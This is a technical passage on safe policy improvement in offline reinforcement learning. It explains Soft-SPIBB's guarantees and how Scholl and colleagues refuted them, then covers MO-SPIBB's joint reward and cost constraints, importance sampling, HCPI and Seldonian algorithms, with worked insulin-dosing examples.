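Soft-SPIBB meets the theorem's advantage condition if it stops after one round of policy iteration, because that round chooses actions by their value under the baseline. Later rounds use values under the improved policy, which can rank actions differently. Suppose an action leads to a state where the baseline usually makes a poor choice. If the baseline is followed afterwards, this action is worth 0.8, while the baseline's usual action is worth 1.0. Once the learner has corrected the later choice, the action may be worth 1.2, and the next round moves probability towards it. The resulting policy is better in the estimated model but no longer meets the advantage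 condition.

In the random environments, the version that stops after one round was no safer in practice, and it fell short of the optimum on larger datasets.

For the full algorithm, Nadjahi and colleagues proved another theorem, which drops the advantage condition. It uses e, the error function for transition probabilities, which is almost twice as large as e_Q in the 25-state example, so the same budget allows only about half as much change. The theorem also needs an extra assumption. There must be a constant κ, smaller than 1/γ, such that for every state and action

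Σ e(s′, a′) π_b(a′ | s′) P(s′ | s, a) ≤ κ e(s, a), summed over the next states s′ and next actions a′.

The proof requires that the average error one step later not be much larger than the present one, because the error in an action-value accumulates over steps. It consists of the error in the present step plus γ times the average error in the next action-value, which in turn includes the errors of later steps. The budget limits only changes weighted by e(s, a), so the accumulated error must be at most a constant multiple of e(s, a). If the average error grows by at most a factor of κ per step, discounting makes each term at most κγ times the one before, and the series adds up to no more than e(s, a)/(1 − κγ).

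The resulting guarantee is

J_R(π) − J_R(π_b) ≥ [ J_R(π, M̂) − J_R(π_b, M̂) ] − 2 D V_max − (1 + γ) ε V_max / ( (1 − γ)² (1 − κγ) ),

where D measures how far the baseline's discounted visits to each state differ between the real environment and the estimated model. With γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, the last term is 15,600 ε V_max. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than the bound for SPIBB, but argue that the method can search more policies.

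### Where the proofs fail

Simão and colleagues repeated the safety claim in 2019. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Scholl (2021) revealed that the theory did not cover the published algorithms and showed that tighter restrictions could restore a guarantee. Scholl and three co-authors then published the result in a conference paper, *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022), and later that year in the longer version with the complete proof.

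The extra assumption is false in very simple environments. Scholl and colleagues consider a starting state with one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If n = 2 and the data contain 100 visits to the starting state, an even split gives each final state 50 visits and an error √2, or about 1.41, times as large as the error at the start. An uneven split makes the average error larger. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05. In general, the average error in the final states is at least √n times the error at the start, so two final states are enough to violate the assumption for any γ above about 0.71.

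Records become sparse in this way wherever one action leads to many states that the process reaches only through that action. If the process also reaches those states in other ways, there are more records of them and the assumption may hold for some pairs, but the theorem needs it to hold for all of them. Scholl and colleagues checked the random environments from the original experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held for every pair, so the theorem did not apply to the original experiments.

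The one-step theorem has a different flaw, in its bound on the error of the action-values. Nadjahi and colleagues derive e_Q from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent observations. But the algorithm computes Q̂_b from the estimated model, by chaining together transition probabilities from different parts of the data, rather than by averaging observed returns. Scholl and colleagues say they do not know how to apply the inequality to such a quantity. The 2018 workshop paper had linked the smaller error function to a Monte Carlo estimate, which does average the returns observed after an action, but its algorithms also computed their values from the model. SPIBB's proof has a similar gap in its treatment of long steps, although Scholl and colleagues still class SPIBB as provably safe.

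The full algorithm also fails to meet the one-step theorem's advantage condition, so Nadjahi and colleagues restricted that theorem to the one-round versions. The full algorithm's proof therefore depended entirely on the theorem with the false assumption. The one-round versions meet the condition, but with action-values from the model, and nobody has established the error bound for those values.

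None of this shows that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. Scholl and colleagues refute an assumption and a step in a proof, but give no example in which the algorithm loses more than the theorems allow. Such an example would be hard to find at the budgets used in practice, where the theorems allow more loss than is possible.

### The repaired algorithm

Scholl and colleagues kept the structure of the one-step proof and changed the estimate. For each state and action, they average the discounted returns that the data contain from that point on. Hoeffding's inequality applies to this Monte Carlo estimate if the returns are independent. A policy that stays within the budget, with e_Q as the error function, and is advantageous according to the Monte Carlo estimate then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

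J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_b) − ε G_max / (1 − γ).

G_max is the largest possible absolute value of the return from a single run. It replaces V_max, which bounds only expected returns, because the return from a single run can exceed the expected return of every policy.

Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, works like the approximate algorithm but also checks whether the policy is still advantageous. It still searches with action-values from the estimated model and can run for many rounds. It uses the Monte Carlo estimate only to check the result. In the three-action state, the transfer from the first action to the third passes this check if the observed returns after the third action were higher on average. The condition is linear in the action probabilities, so a learner could impose one such condition on reward and another on cost.

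The assumption that returns are independent is restrictive. If a patient is in the same state in two successive hours and receives the same dose, the two returns share almost all their later rewards. Counting them as two independent observations underestimates the error. Using only the first occurrence of each state-action pair in a trajectory avoids this problem but leaves fewer observations.

Scholl and colleagues also proposed a version without a proof, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which charges only for increases in probability:

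Σ e(s, a) · max( 0, π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ) ≤ ε, summed over the actions a.

In the example, the learner could now move 0.1 to the third action instead of 0.083. The difference is larger when a rare action looks bad. If the third action's estimated value were 0.2, the learner could move all of that action's 0.2 probability to the second action, using 0.08 of the budget. Under the original rule, moving 0.071 would use up the budget. Like the SPIBB variant that may lower but never raise the probability of uncertain actions, this version relies on rare actions usually being poor.

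### Proven and heuristic versions compared

Scholl and colleagues ran each algorithm 10,000 times on two benchmarks. One was the set of random environments with an added goal, again with strong baselines. In the other, Wet Chicken, a boat on a river earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again upstream if it goes over. The river has 25 positions, and currents and turbulence vary across it. The baseline heads for the middle and paddles back once it is there, but takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. Its return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for purely random actions and 43.1 for the best policy.

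The methods based on baseline bootstrapping came out in much the same order on both benchmarks:

| Algorithm | Restriction on the new policy | Proof of safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | weighted increases stay within ε | none | best on average and in the worst 1 per cent |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | weighted changes stay within ε | refuted in 2022 | next best |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | weighted changes stay within ε, and the policy is advantageous in the observed returns | yes, if returns are independent | slightly behind Approx-Soft-SPIBB |
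| SPIBB | actions below the threshold keep their baseline probability | yes, from 2019 | behind the soft versions |

The SPIBB variant that can lower the probability of uncertain actions also did worse than the soft versions. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, had the highest average performance, especially on large datasets. In the worst 1 per cent of runs, the methods that restrict the policy generally did better. The main exception was DUIPI, which estimates the variance of each action-value and penalises uncertain ones. It outperformed the policy-restricting methods on large datasets in the random environments but did poorly on Wet Chicken.

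The advantage condition therefore reduced performance only slightly, but these runs did not have a meaningful guarantee either. Scholl and colleagues chose the settings for performance alone, with δ = 1, so the theorem holds with a probability of at least zero. On Wet Chicken they set ε = 1 for the repaired algorithm, and G_max is 40 once returns are centred on zero. The bound then permits a loss of 800, although possible returns span only 80. A useful bound needs an ε about a hundred times smaller and far more data. Wet Chicken also has no natural end, so returns from a single long run overlap, and it is doubtful whether they meet the independence condition.

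A user with a few thousand records therefore has to choose between the repaired algorithm and the heuristic ones based on experiments rather than proofs. The experiments favour the heuristic that restricts only increases in an action's probability, but they come from settings where most rarely tried actions were poor, apart from those leading to the added goal. That heuristic would be riskier if the baseline rarely used some good actions, such as a treatment that clinicians avoid out of habit.

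### After the refutation

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes do not appear to have published a reply. Wienhöft and colleagues in 2023, Engelen and colleagues in 2025 and Galesloot and colleagues in 2026 extended the theory, building on SPIBB's count threshold and not on the budget.

The ingredients of the repair do reappear in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, which cites both the original Soft-SPIBB paper and the refutation. Its algorithm changes the policy only where an action has at least N∧ records and its average observed return is no lower than the average for the state. Everywhere else it leaves the decision to the baseline, so it does not need to know the baseline's probabilities. The guarantee again combines Monte Carlo returns with an advantage condition, but here every action the learner chooses has to pass the test, whereas Scholl and colleagues apply it to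 the policy's average in each state. The proof uses only the first visit in each trajectory, which deals with repeated visits. The permitted loss is

( V_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( log( C / δ ) / N∧ ),

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ records. The proof does not explain why the same data can be used both to select these pairs and to test them.

In a gridworld with 100 squares, the baseline was optimal except in a few states, where it chose the worst action 90 per cent of the time. Over 500 random datasets, the algorithm safely improved on this baseline and matched the average return of the competing algorithms. SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate the baseline from the data.

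## How can the method protect cost as well as reward?

Soft-SPIBB limits how far a new policy can move from the baseline, but it chooses the new policy by reward alone. In the three-action state, it shifts probability to the third action because that action has the highest estimated value, and it would do so even if that action also caused the most harm. In 2021, Satija and colleagues extended Soft-SPIBB to several signals, such as reward and cost, and called the result multi-objective SPIBB, or MO-SPIBB. The user sets a weight for each signal, and the learner looks for the policy with the best weighted total among those that are no worse than the baseline on any signal.

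### A weighted objective with separate constraints

With one reward and one cost, the task is to

maximise λ_R J_R(π) − λ_C J_C(π)

subject to J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_b) − ζ and J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_b) + ζ,

where the two conditions are the joint guarantee and the preference weights λ_R and λ_C are zero or larger. (Satija and colleagues write costs as negative rewards, so in their notation every signal has a plus sign and the same inequality.)

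The weights guide the search but do not appear in the constraints. With λ_C = 0, the learner does not try to lower the cost, but it is still not allowed to increase it. Satija and colleagues present this as protection against user mistakes, since people often choose weights that do not reflect what they want.

It might seem simpler to put one constraint on the weighted sum:

λ_R [ J_R(π) − J_R(π_b) ] − λ_C [ J_C(π) − J_C(π_b) ] ≥ −ζ.

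This lets the cost return rise by λ_R / λ_C times the gain in reward, plus a small allowance for ζ, so a large enough gain can offset any rise in cost. In the sepsis estimates, two separate constraints reject both the policy that optimised survival alone and the one that optimised cost alone, but no pair of weights does. The hospital would have to weight cost more than 2.3 times as heavily as survival to reject the first policy, and survival more than twice as heavily as cost to reject the second.

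Researchers who work with several objectives often try to compute the whole Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy can beat on one signal without doing worse on another. A hospital could then compare the trade-offs and pick one. Satija and colleagues instead ask for the weights in advance and return a single policy, because they doubt that anyone can make claims about optimality from fixed data without unrealistic assumptions. A frontier computed in the estimated model would also be over-optimistic, like Basic RL, since it would consist of the policies that look best in that model. But the user then has to choose the weights without seeing the trade-offs they lead to.

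Later work on one-step decisions also separates what to maximise from what to protect. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology company that decides which users should get text messages. The company wants to raise user retention, its goal outcome, without letting the cost of the messages, a guardrail outcome, grow too much. Each guardrail has its own tolerance, expressed as a share of the baseline's value, whereas MO-SPIBB uses the same ζ for every signal. SNPL protects the goal only if it is also listed as a guardrail. The method does not extend to insulin dosing or sepsis treatment, because it assumes that actions do not affect which situations arise later.

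### The linear program in each state

J_R and J_C depend on the whole policy at once. MO-SPIBB replaces the conditions on them with conditions that it can check one state at a time. Like Soft-SPIBB, it uses policy iteration. In each round, it computes the current policy's action-values for reward and cost in the estimated model, Q̂_R and Q̂_C, and then solves the following problem in every state s:

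maximise Σ π(a | s) · [ λ_R Q̂_R(s, a) − λ_C Q̂_C(s, a) ]

subject to

- the Soft-SPIBB budget: Σ e(s, a) · | π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) | ≤ ε;
- the reward constraint: Σ π(a | s) · Â_R(s, a) ≥ 0;
- the cost constraint: Σ π(a | s) · Â_C(s, a) ≤ 0.

All sums run over actions, and the probabilities must be non-negative and add to 1. Â_R and Â_C are the baseline's advantages in the estimated model, so a negative Â_C means the action should lower the cost.

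The action-values in the objective change each round as the policy improves, but the advantages in the constraints stay the same because they always refer to the baseline.

A solution always exists because the baseline meets all the constraints. It uses none of the budget, and its own advantages average to zero in every state. If no better policy is available, the learner copies the baseline.

Everything in the problem is linear except the absolute values in the budget. Nadjahi and colleagues had already handled these by giving each action an extra variable that must be at least as large as the increase or decrease in that action's probability. The budget then applies to the extra variables. In the sepsis task, which has 25 possible treatments, each state needs a linear program with 50 variables and about 80 constraints. Only two of those constraints come from the signals, and a standard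 solver handles the problem easily.

Most of the extra computation goes to evaluating policies, because each signal needs its own action-values. For d signals, Satija and colleagues estimate that evaluation takes on the order of d |S|³ steps and the linear programs |S| |A|² (|A| + d). In the sepsis task, which has 750 states and two signals, evaluation takes roughly 840 million steps and the linear programs 13 million. A second signal therefore about doubles the computing time, which depends far more on the number of states than on the number of signals.

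### Why a second signal needs its own constraint

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB have no advantage constraints. The reason why MO-SPIBB needs them comes from the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. For reward, it states that

J_R(π) − J_R(π_b) = ( 1 / (1 − γ) ) · Σ ρ(s) Σ π(a | s) · A_R(s, a).

The outer sum is over states and the inner sum is over actions. A_R is the baseline's reward advantage, and ρ(s) is the share of discounted time the new policy spends in state s, so the shares add up to 1.

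The lemma follows from replacing the baseline with the new policy one decision at a time. If the new policy makes the first t decisions and the baseline makes the rest, letting the new policy make one more changes the return by γ^t times the average advantage of the action it takes at that step. Adding up these changes for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the new policy's return minus the baseline's. The factor in front, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on.

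Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, state the lemma for any bounded signal and apply it to the reward and to each cost. Satija and colleagues leave out the factor 1/(1 − γ), although they define ρ as shares. Their argument needs only the sign of the difference, so the omission does no harm there. Anyone who used their formula to calculate the size of an improvement with γ = 0.99 would get a number 100 times too small. (The formula behind Soft-SPIBB's one-step theorem is the same lemma, with the number of visits d(s) in place of ρ(s) / (1 − γ).)

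The lemma holds in any decision process, including the estimated model. If the new policy's average reward advantage is at least zero in every state, each term in the sum is at least zero, so the policy's estimated return is no lower than the baseline's. Likewise, if its average cost advantage is at most zero in every state, its estimated cost return is no higher than the baseline's.

With a single signal, the learner gets this property without asking for it. In the first round, it picks the best policy within the budget according to the baseline's action-values. The baseline is one of the options, so the choice cannot have a negative average advantage. With two signals, the same reasoning covers only the weighted sum:

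λ_R Σ π(a | s) · Â_R(s, a) − λ_C Σ π(a | s) · Â_C(s, a) ≥ 0.

A large reward advantage can also hide a rise in cost within a single state, so the learner must constrain reward and cost separately.

In the single-signal algorithms, the condition is strictly automatic only in the first round, although Satija and colleagues say that it is automatic. The explicit constraints enforce it in later rounds too.

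### The three-action state with costs

Suppose the three actions also have estimated cost values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, and the user cares only about reward, so λ_C = 0.

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Estimated reward value | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Estimated cost value | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Soft-SPIBB's probability | 0.417 | 0.3 | 0.283 |
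| MO-SPIBB's probability | 0.367 | 0.4 | 0.233 |

The baseline's average cost is 0.23. Soft-SPIBB's transfer from the first action to the third raises it to about 0.255.

MO-SPIBB must offset the added cost of each such move with a saving elsewhere. Moving one unit of probability from the first action to the third adds 0.3 to the cost, while moving one unit to the second saves 0.1. The learner therefore moves three times as much to the second action as to the third. The budget of 0.1 allows it to move 0.1 to the second action and about 0.033 to the third. This keeps the cost in this state at 0.23, but the estimated reward rises by about 0.107, roughly a third less than the 0.167 gained with Soft-SPIBB.

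A user could not have obtained this policy, which splits the budget between the second and third actions, by adjusting the weights alone. Without the cost constraint, a learner whose cost weight is less than 2.4 times its reward weight puts the whole budget on the third action, which raises the cost. With a cost weight slightly above that threshold, it puts the whole budget on the second action, which lowers the cost to about 0.213 but increases the reward by only 0.067. With the constraint, MO-SPIBB returns the same split for every cost weight below the threshold, so in this state the user doesn't need to choose the weight precisely.

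The number of actions also matters. With only two actions, the learner can only move probability from one to the other. If the action with the higher reward also has the higher cost, no change satisfies both constraints and the learner has to copy the baseline. With three actions, the learner can shift probability in two independent ways, which is usually enough to improve one signal without worsening the other. When there are more signals than independent shifts, there may be no acceptable change.

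The constraint uses estimated costs, and the estimate for the third action comes from only two records. If that action's true cost value is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the baseline's average cost is 0.31 and the new policy's is about 0.323. The cost constraint does not account for this error. Only the budget limits its effect, by keeping the change in the third action's probability small.

### The error bound and the guarantee

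For both conditions to hold together with probability 1 − δ, the error bounds for both signals have to hold together. Consider one state-action pair with N records and one signal whose values lie between −r_max and r_max. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the recorded average is wrong by more than e · r_max is at most 2 exp(−N e² / 2). With |S| |A| pairs and d signals, the probability that at least one of these averages is wrong by that much is at most |S| |A| d times as large. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for e gives

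e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · log( 2 |S| |A| d / δ ) ).

The error grows slowly with the number of signals, because that number appears only inside a logarithm under a square root. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, a second signal makes the error 4.5 per cent larger, which about 9 per cent more records would offset. Ten signals make the error 14 per cent larger than one does. Cho and colleagues get a similar pattern in one-step decisions, where the number of guardrails multiplies the number of candidate policies inside a logarithm.

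Adding signals weakens the guarantee even less with the larger error function, which covers whole transition distributions. All signals share the same transitions, so that part of the bound does not depend on the number of signals, d. If one function covers both transitions and rewards, Satija and colleagues show that the error probability set aside for the d signals is only d / 2^|S| of the amount set aside for transitions. For two signals and 25 states, that is about six parts in a hundred million. A second signal therefore does much more harm by reducing the policy's freedom in each state than by reducing statistical certainty.

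Their main theoretical result, Proposition 3.1, states that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy satisfies, in every state s,

V_R^π(s) ≥ V_R^π_b(s) − ε V_max / (1 − γ)

V_C^π(s) ≤ V_C^π_b(s) + ε V_max / (1 − γ).

The values V_R and V_C in the starting state are the return and the cost return, so the proposition gives the joint guarantee with ζ = ε V_max / (1 − γ). The argument applies to each signal separately, so a cost with a smaller maximum could have its own V_max, which would reduce its permitted rise.

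The guarantee would also hold if the same data were used repeatedly. If the error bounds hold, they hold for every state-action pair at once, so every policy that satisfies the constraints is safe. A user can therefore try several sets of weights and keep whichever policy seems best, without raising δ. This partly makes up for having to choose the weights in advance.

### How much of the proof survives

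Satija and colleagues prove the proposition by applying Soft-SPIBB's one-step theorem to the reward and cost signals separately. Scholl and colleagues refuted parts of the Soft-SPIBB theory in 2022, and their objections affect some parts of MO-SPIBB more than others.

The false assumption about how errors grow from one step to the next does not matter here, because the one-step theorem does not use it. Unlike Soft-SPIBB's full algorithm, MO-SPIBB keeps the advantage condition after the first round, so it can run until the policy stops changing.

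Two discrepancies in the proof are harmless. Satija and colleagues treat the advantage condition as equivalent to an estimated return no lower than the baseline's, but Nadjahi and colleagues had pointed out that the condition implies such a return and need not follow from it. The theorem requires the stricter, state-by-state condition, which the linear program imposes. The theorem also requires e_Q, the error function for action-values, while the program uses e, the error function for transitions. Since e is larger in any realistic case, a policy that stays within the budget under e also stays within it under e_Q.

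A serious flaw remains. MO-SPIBB, like Soft-SPIBB, computes its action-values from the estimated model, and nobody has proved the theorem's error bound for such values. Using the larger function e does not fix this, because e bounds the error of a single step, while an action-value also includes the errors of all later steps. Proposition 3.1 therefore has no valid proof for the algorithm as published, though it may still be true.

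The repair that Scholl and colleagues devised for one signal carries over to two. With Q̄_R and Q̄_C for the Monte Carlo averages of the observed returns and cost returns, the two advantage constraints become

Σ Q̄_R(s, a) · [ π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ] ≥ 0

Σ Q̄_C(s, a) · [ π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ] ≤ 0,

summed over the actions. Both are linear, so the program keeps its form and only some of its coefficients change. An action without records has no average, but it also has an infinite error, so its probability cannot change and the missing number drops out.

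The proof for cost then mirrors the one for reward. The cost return rises by at most ε G_max / (1 − γ), where G_max now also bounds the cost return from a single run. If the error function includes the factor d inside its logarithm, the reward and cost bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires the returns for each state-action pair to be independent, as in the single-signal version.

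Using observed returns can also reduce the error for a rare cost. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how much the returns vary. Scholl and colleagues give an alternative error function, based on an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, that is smaller when the variance is low. Suppose that the cost return after some action is zero in 99 per cent of cases and at its maximum in the other 1 per cent. With 1,000 records, 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the ordinary error for a single signal is about 0.12 and the variance-based error about 0.05. With only 50 records, the ordinary error is the smaller of the two, at about 0.55 compared with 0.85. A learner with plenty of data could therefore give the cost its own budget based on the variance-based error, which would guarantee a tighter limit on the rise in cost. In single-reward experiments, however, Scholl and colleagues found that the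 alternative function did not significantly improve performance.

### Whether the probability concerns datasets or models

Satija and colleagues write their guarantee as a probability given the data and describe the approach as Bayesian, following Laroche and colleagues. A probability over environments needs a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about how likely each environment is, but MO-SPIBB never specifies one.

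The proof supports the other reading, in which the probability is over datasets. Like SPIBB's proof, it relies on an inequality about random data, and Scholl and colleagues mark the probability in their own theorem as being over datasets. Such a guarantee needs no prior, but *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) points out that it may need an excessive amount of data without a good prior.

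The difference matters to a hospital that has one set of records and one proposed policy. Suppose a method returns the baseline for 95 of every 100 datasets that could have arisen, and a harmful policy for the other five. It meets the guarantee with δ = 0.1, yet every change it proposes is harmful. The guarantee means only that the procedure, counting the times when it changes nothing, does harm beyond the margin on at most one dataset in ten. It does not mean that a proposed new policy has a 90 per cent chance of being safe.

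### The price of a condition in every state

The joint guarantee concerns total reward and total cost, but the linear program forbids an estimated loss on either signal in any state. This is stricter than necessary and can rule out policies that improve both totals.

As an invented example, suppose that every heart-surgery patient passes through two states, once each. In the first, glucose is high, and a larger insulin dose would bring it down faster. In the second, glucose is near the lower limit, and a smaller dose would be safer. The first dose does not affect the patient's condition in the second state, and discounting is negligible over such a short time. Compared with the baseline, the alternative doses have these effects per 100 patients:

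| | Larger dose in the first state | Smaller dose in the second state | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the target range | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| Hours below 70 mg/dL | +1 | −3 | −2 |

MO-SPIBB rejects the larger dose because it raises the cost, and the smaller dose because it lowers the reward. If these are the only alternatives, the learner returns the baseline. But a policy that makes both changes gives patients eight more hours in range and two fewer hours of low glucose.

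The constraints also rule out an action that lowers the total cost only if the learner corrects a mistake the baseline makes later. Further rounds of policy iteration do not help, because the advantages in the constraints are always calculated with the baseline making the later decisions.

This strictness is justified when the data are fixed, because the total effect of the two dose changes depends on how often patients reach each state, which the learner knows only from the estimated model. If patients actually reached the first state four times for every visit to the second, the two changes together would add four hours of low glucose for every three they saved. The policy would raise the cost and still satisfy a constraint on the estimated total. With a constraint in every state, each term in the lemma has the right sign, apart from errors in the advantages, so the frequencies do not matter.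 The proof of the one-step theorem relies on this.

Such caution is less necessary when the learner can act in its environment. The algorithm of Belouadah and colleagues constrains the average cost advantage over the states that the policy visits, so a decrease in one state can offset an increase in another. In each round, it collects new trajectories with the current policy, which provide data on the states that policy visits.

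Earlier work on fixed cost limits faced the same trade-off. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, replaced a limit on total cost with a requirement that, in every state, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come stay within the limit. They acknowledge that these conditions are generally stronger than the original limit and that the final policy may therefore be suboptimal, and they leave the size of the loss as an open question.

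Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) had loosened such conditions in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a baseline that meets the cost limit and assign each state a cost allowance. In every state, the immediate cost plus the expected allowance of the next state must not exceed that state's allowance. If the allowance is simply the baseline's expected future cost, this is the same as MO-SPIBB's cost constraint. When the baseline's total cost is below the limit, Chow and colleagues add the unused part of the limit to the allowances, so the learner can accept higher expected future cost in some states.

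MO-SPIBB sets its limit at the baseline's own cost, so no part of the limit is unused and it could only distribute the margin ζ. By the performance difference lemma, allowing an average cost advantage of up to (1 − γ)ζ in every state raises the estimated cost return by at most ζ. With γ = 0.99, a margin of one hour per patient allows a rise of 0.01 hours in each state, just enough for the larger dose. The smaller dose loses 0.02 hours in range per patient, so it needs a margin of two hours on the reward. To save each patient about a minute of low glucose, the hospital would have to accept a much weaker guarantee that permits losses of an hour or more per patient.

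## Can a new policy be tested on held-out data before it is accepted?

MO-SPIBB's guarantee depends on an error bound that nobody has proved for values computed from the estimated model. Another approach allows any method of finding a new policy. The organisation sets some records aside, uses them to estimate the finished policy's return and cost return, and keeps the baseline unless the policy passes a statistical test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) develops this approach, known as HCPI, for a single reward. The test is difficult mainly because the held-out records come from the baseline and the new policy has never been used.

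### Importance sampling

The usual solution is to give more weight to the recorded trajectories that the new policy would have made more likely. For a trajectory of T steps, the weight is

w = [ π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁) ] × … × [ π(a_T | s_T) / π_b(a_T | s_T) ].

Importance sampling multiplies each observed return by its trajectory's weight and averages the results. The weight is the trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Both probabilities also depend on how the patient responds to each dose, but the response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the method needs no model of the environment.

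Suppose each patient gets one dose of insulin an hour for two hours. Each hour, the baseline gives the usual dose with probability 0.8 and a larger one with probability 0.2. The new policy gives the usual dose with probability 0.4 and the larger one with probability 0.6. The larger dose always brings glucose into range for that hour, the usual dose never does, and there is no discounting.

| Doses | Probability under the baseline | Probability under the new policy | Weight | Hours in range |
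|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger, larger | 0.04 | 0.36 | 9 | 2 |
| larger, usual | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 1 |
| usual, larger | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 1 |
| usual, usual | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |

The baseline's return is 0.4 hours in range, and the new policy's is 1.2. Weighting the baseline's trajectories gives 0.04 × 9 × 2 + 0.16 × 1.5 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 1.2, which equals the new policy's return.

However, more than half of that total comes from the one patient in 25 who receives two larger doses. In a sample of ten patients, there is a 66 per cent chance that nobody received two larger doses, and the estimate then averages only 0.5. Each patient who did receive them adds 1.8 to the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but it is rarely close to the true value.

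Longer trajectories make this much worse. In the example, every extra step doubles the average squared weight, so it reaches 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, after 24 hourly doses. The average weight should be 1, but bringing its standard error down to 0.1 would take about 1.7 billion patients.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) mostly uses a version that weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. This reduces the variance in the two-dose example from 12.2 to 6.1, but the variance still grows with the number of steps.

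Staying close to the baseline helps more. If a policy mixes the action probabilities of the new policy and the baseline, with 10% from the new policy and 90% from the baseline, the average squared importance weight after 24 doses is 1.27. With an equal mix, it is about 212.

Importance sampling also requires the baseline to have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Thomas and colleagues note that otherwise the estimated return is too low, because some of the new policy's trajectories can never appear in the data. Underestimating a reward errs on the side of caution, but underestimating a cost is dangerous because the missing trajectories may be the harmful ones.

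### High-confidence policy improvement

HCPI works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the required return, which may be an estimate of the baseline's. Otherwise report "no solution found", in which case the organisation can keep the baseline.

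The search in step 2 uses the training set to predict each candidate policy's bound on the test set, then picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to pass. With few trajectories, this tends to overfit, producing candidates that look excellent on the training set but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore offer a version that considers only mixtures with the baseline and chooses the mixing weight by cross-validation within the training set.

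They compare three ways of computing the bound. One is a concentration inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that holds without further assumptions. Another is Student's t-test, which treats the average of the n weighted returns as normally distributed:

lower bound = X̄ − t · σ̂ / √n,

where X̄ is that average, σ̂ is the standard deviation of the weighted returns, and t is a value from Student's distribution that depends on δ and n. The last is the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much the average varies.

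To check these bounds, they drew between 20 and 2,000 numbers from a distribution with a long upper tail, as weighted returns often have, and repeated this 100,000 times. The allowed error rate was 5 per cent. The bound from the concentration inequality was never wrong, so it was far too conservative. The t-test's error rate was below 5 per cent in small samples and approached 5 per cent in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 per cent throughout.

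This caution increases the amount of data a learner needs. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill, using the concentration inequality never led to a policy change with 50 trajectories. It led to improvements with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation was used to choose the mixing weight. With 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. In a version that collected new data between tests, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the policies accepted on this task were unsafe, compared with an allowed 5 per cent.

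### The Seldonian framework

HCPI's guarantee covers only the reward. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised the idea to any harm that a user can measure. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if for every harm measure gᵢ it satisfies

P( gᵢ(output of the algorithm) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ.

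A positive gᵢ means unacceptable behaviour, such as more episodes of low glucose than under the existing policy. The probability is over datasets. An algorithm that relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as the normality assumed by the t-test, is only "quasi-Seldonian". SPI algorithms fit the Seldonian definition, where the unacceptable behaviour is a loss of return.

One demonstration uses a program that calculates insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A conventional learner, whose reward already penalised low blood sugar, often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian version had a separate constraint on low blood sugar, and in 200 trials it never returned such a policy. It could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Each trajectory covered one day, so the importance weights did not have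 to cover a long treatment.

### One test for each signal

For a reward and a cost, the organisation can run two tests on the same held-out trajectories. Satija and colleagues describe this as an alternative to MO-SPIBB. With d signals, they run each test at level δ/d. With one reward and one cost, the candidate passes if

Ĵ_R(π) − b_R(δ/2) ≥ μ_R and Ĵ_C(π) + b_C(δ/2) ≤ μ_C,

where Ĵ_R and Ĵ_C are importance-sampling estimates, b_R and b_C are the widths of the confidence bounds, and μ_R and μ_C are the baseline's average return and cost return in the data.

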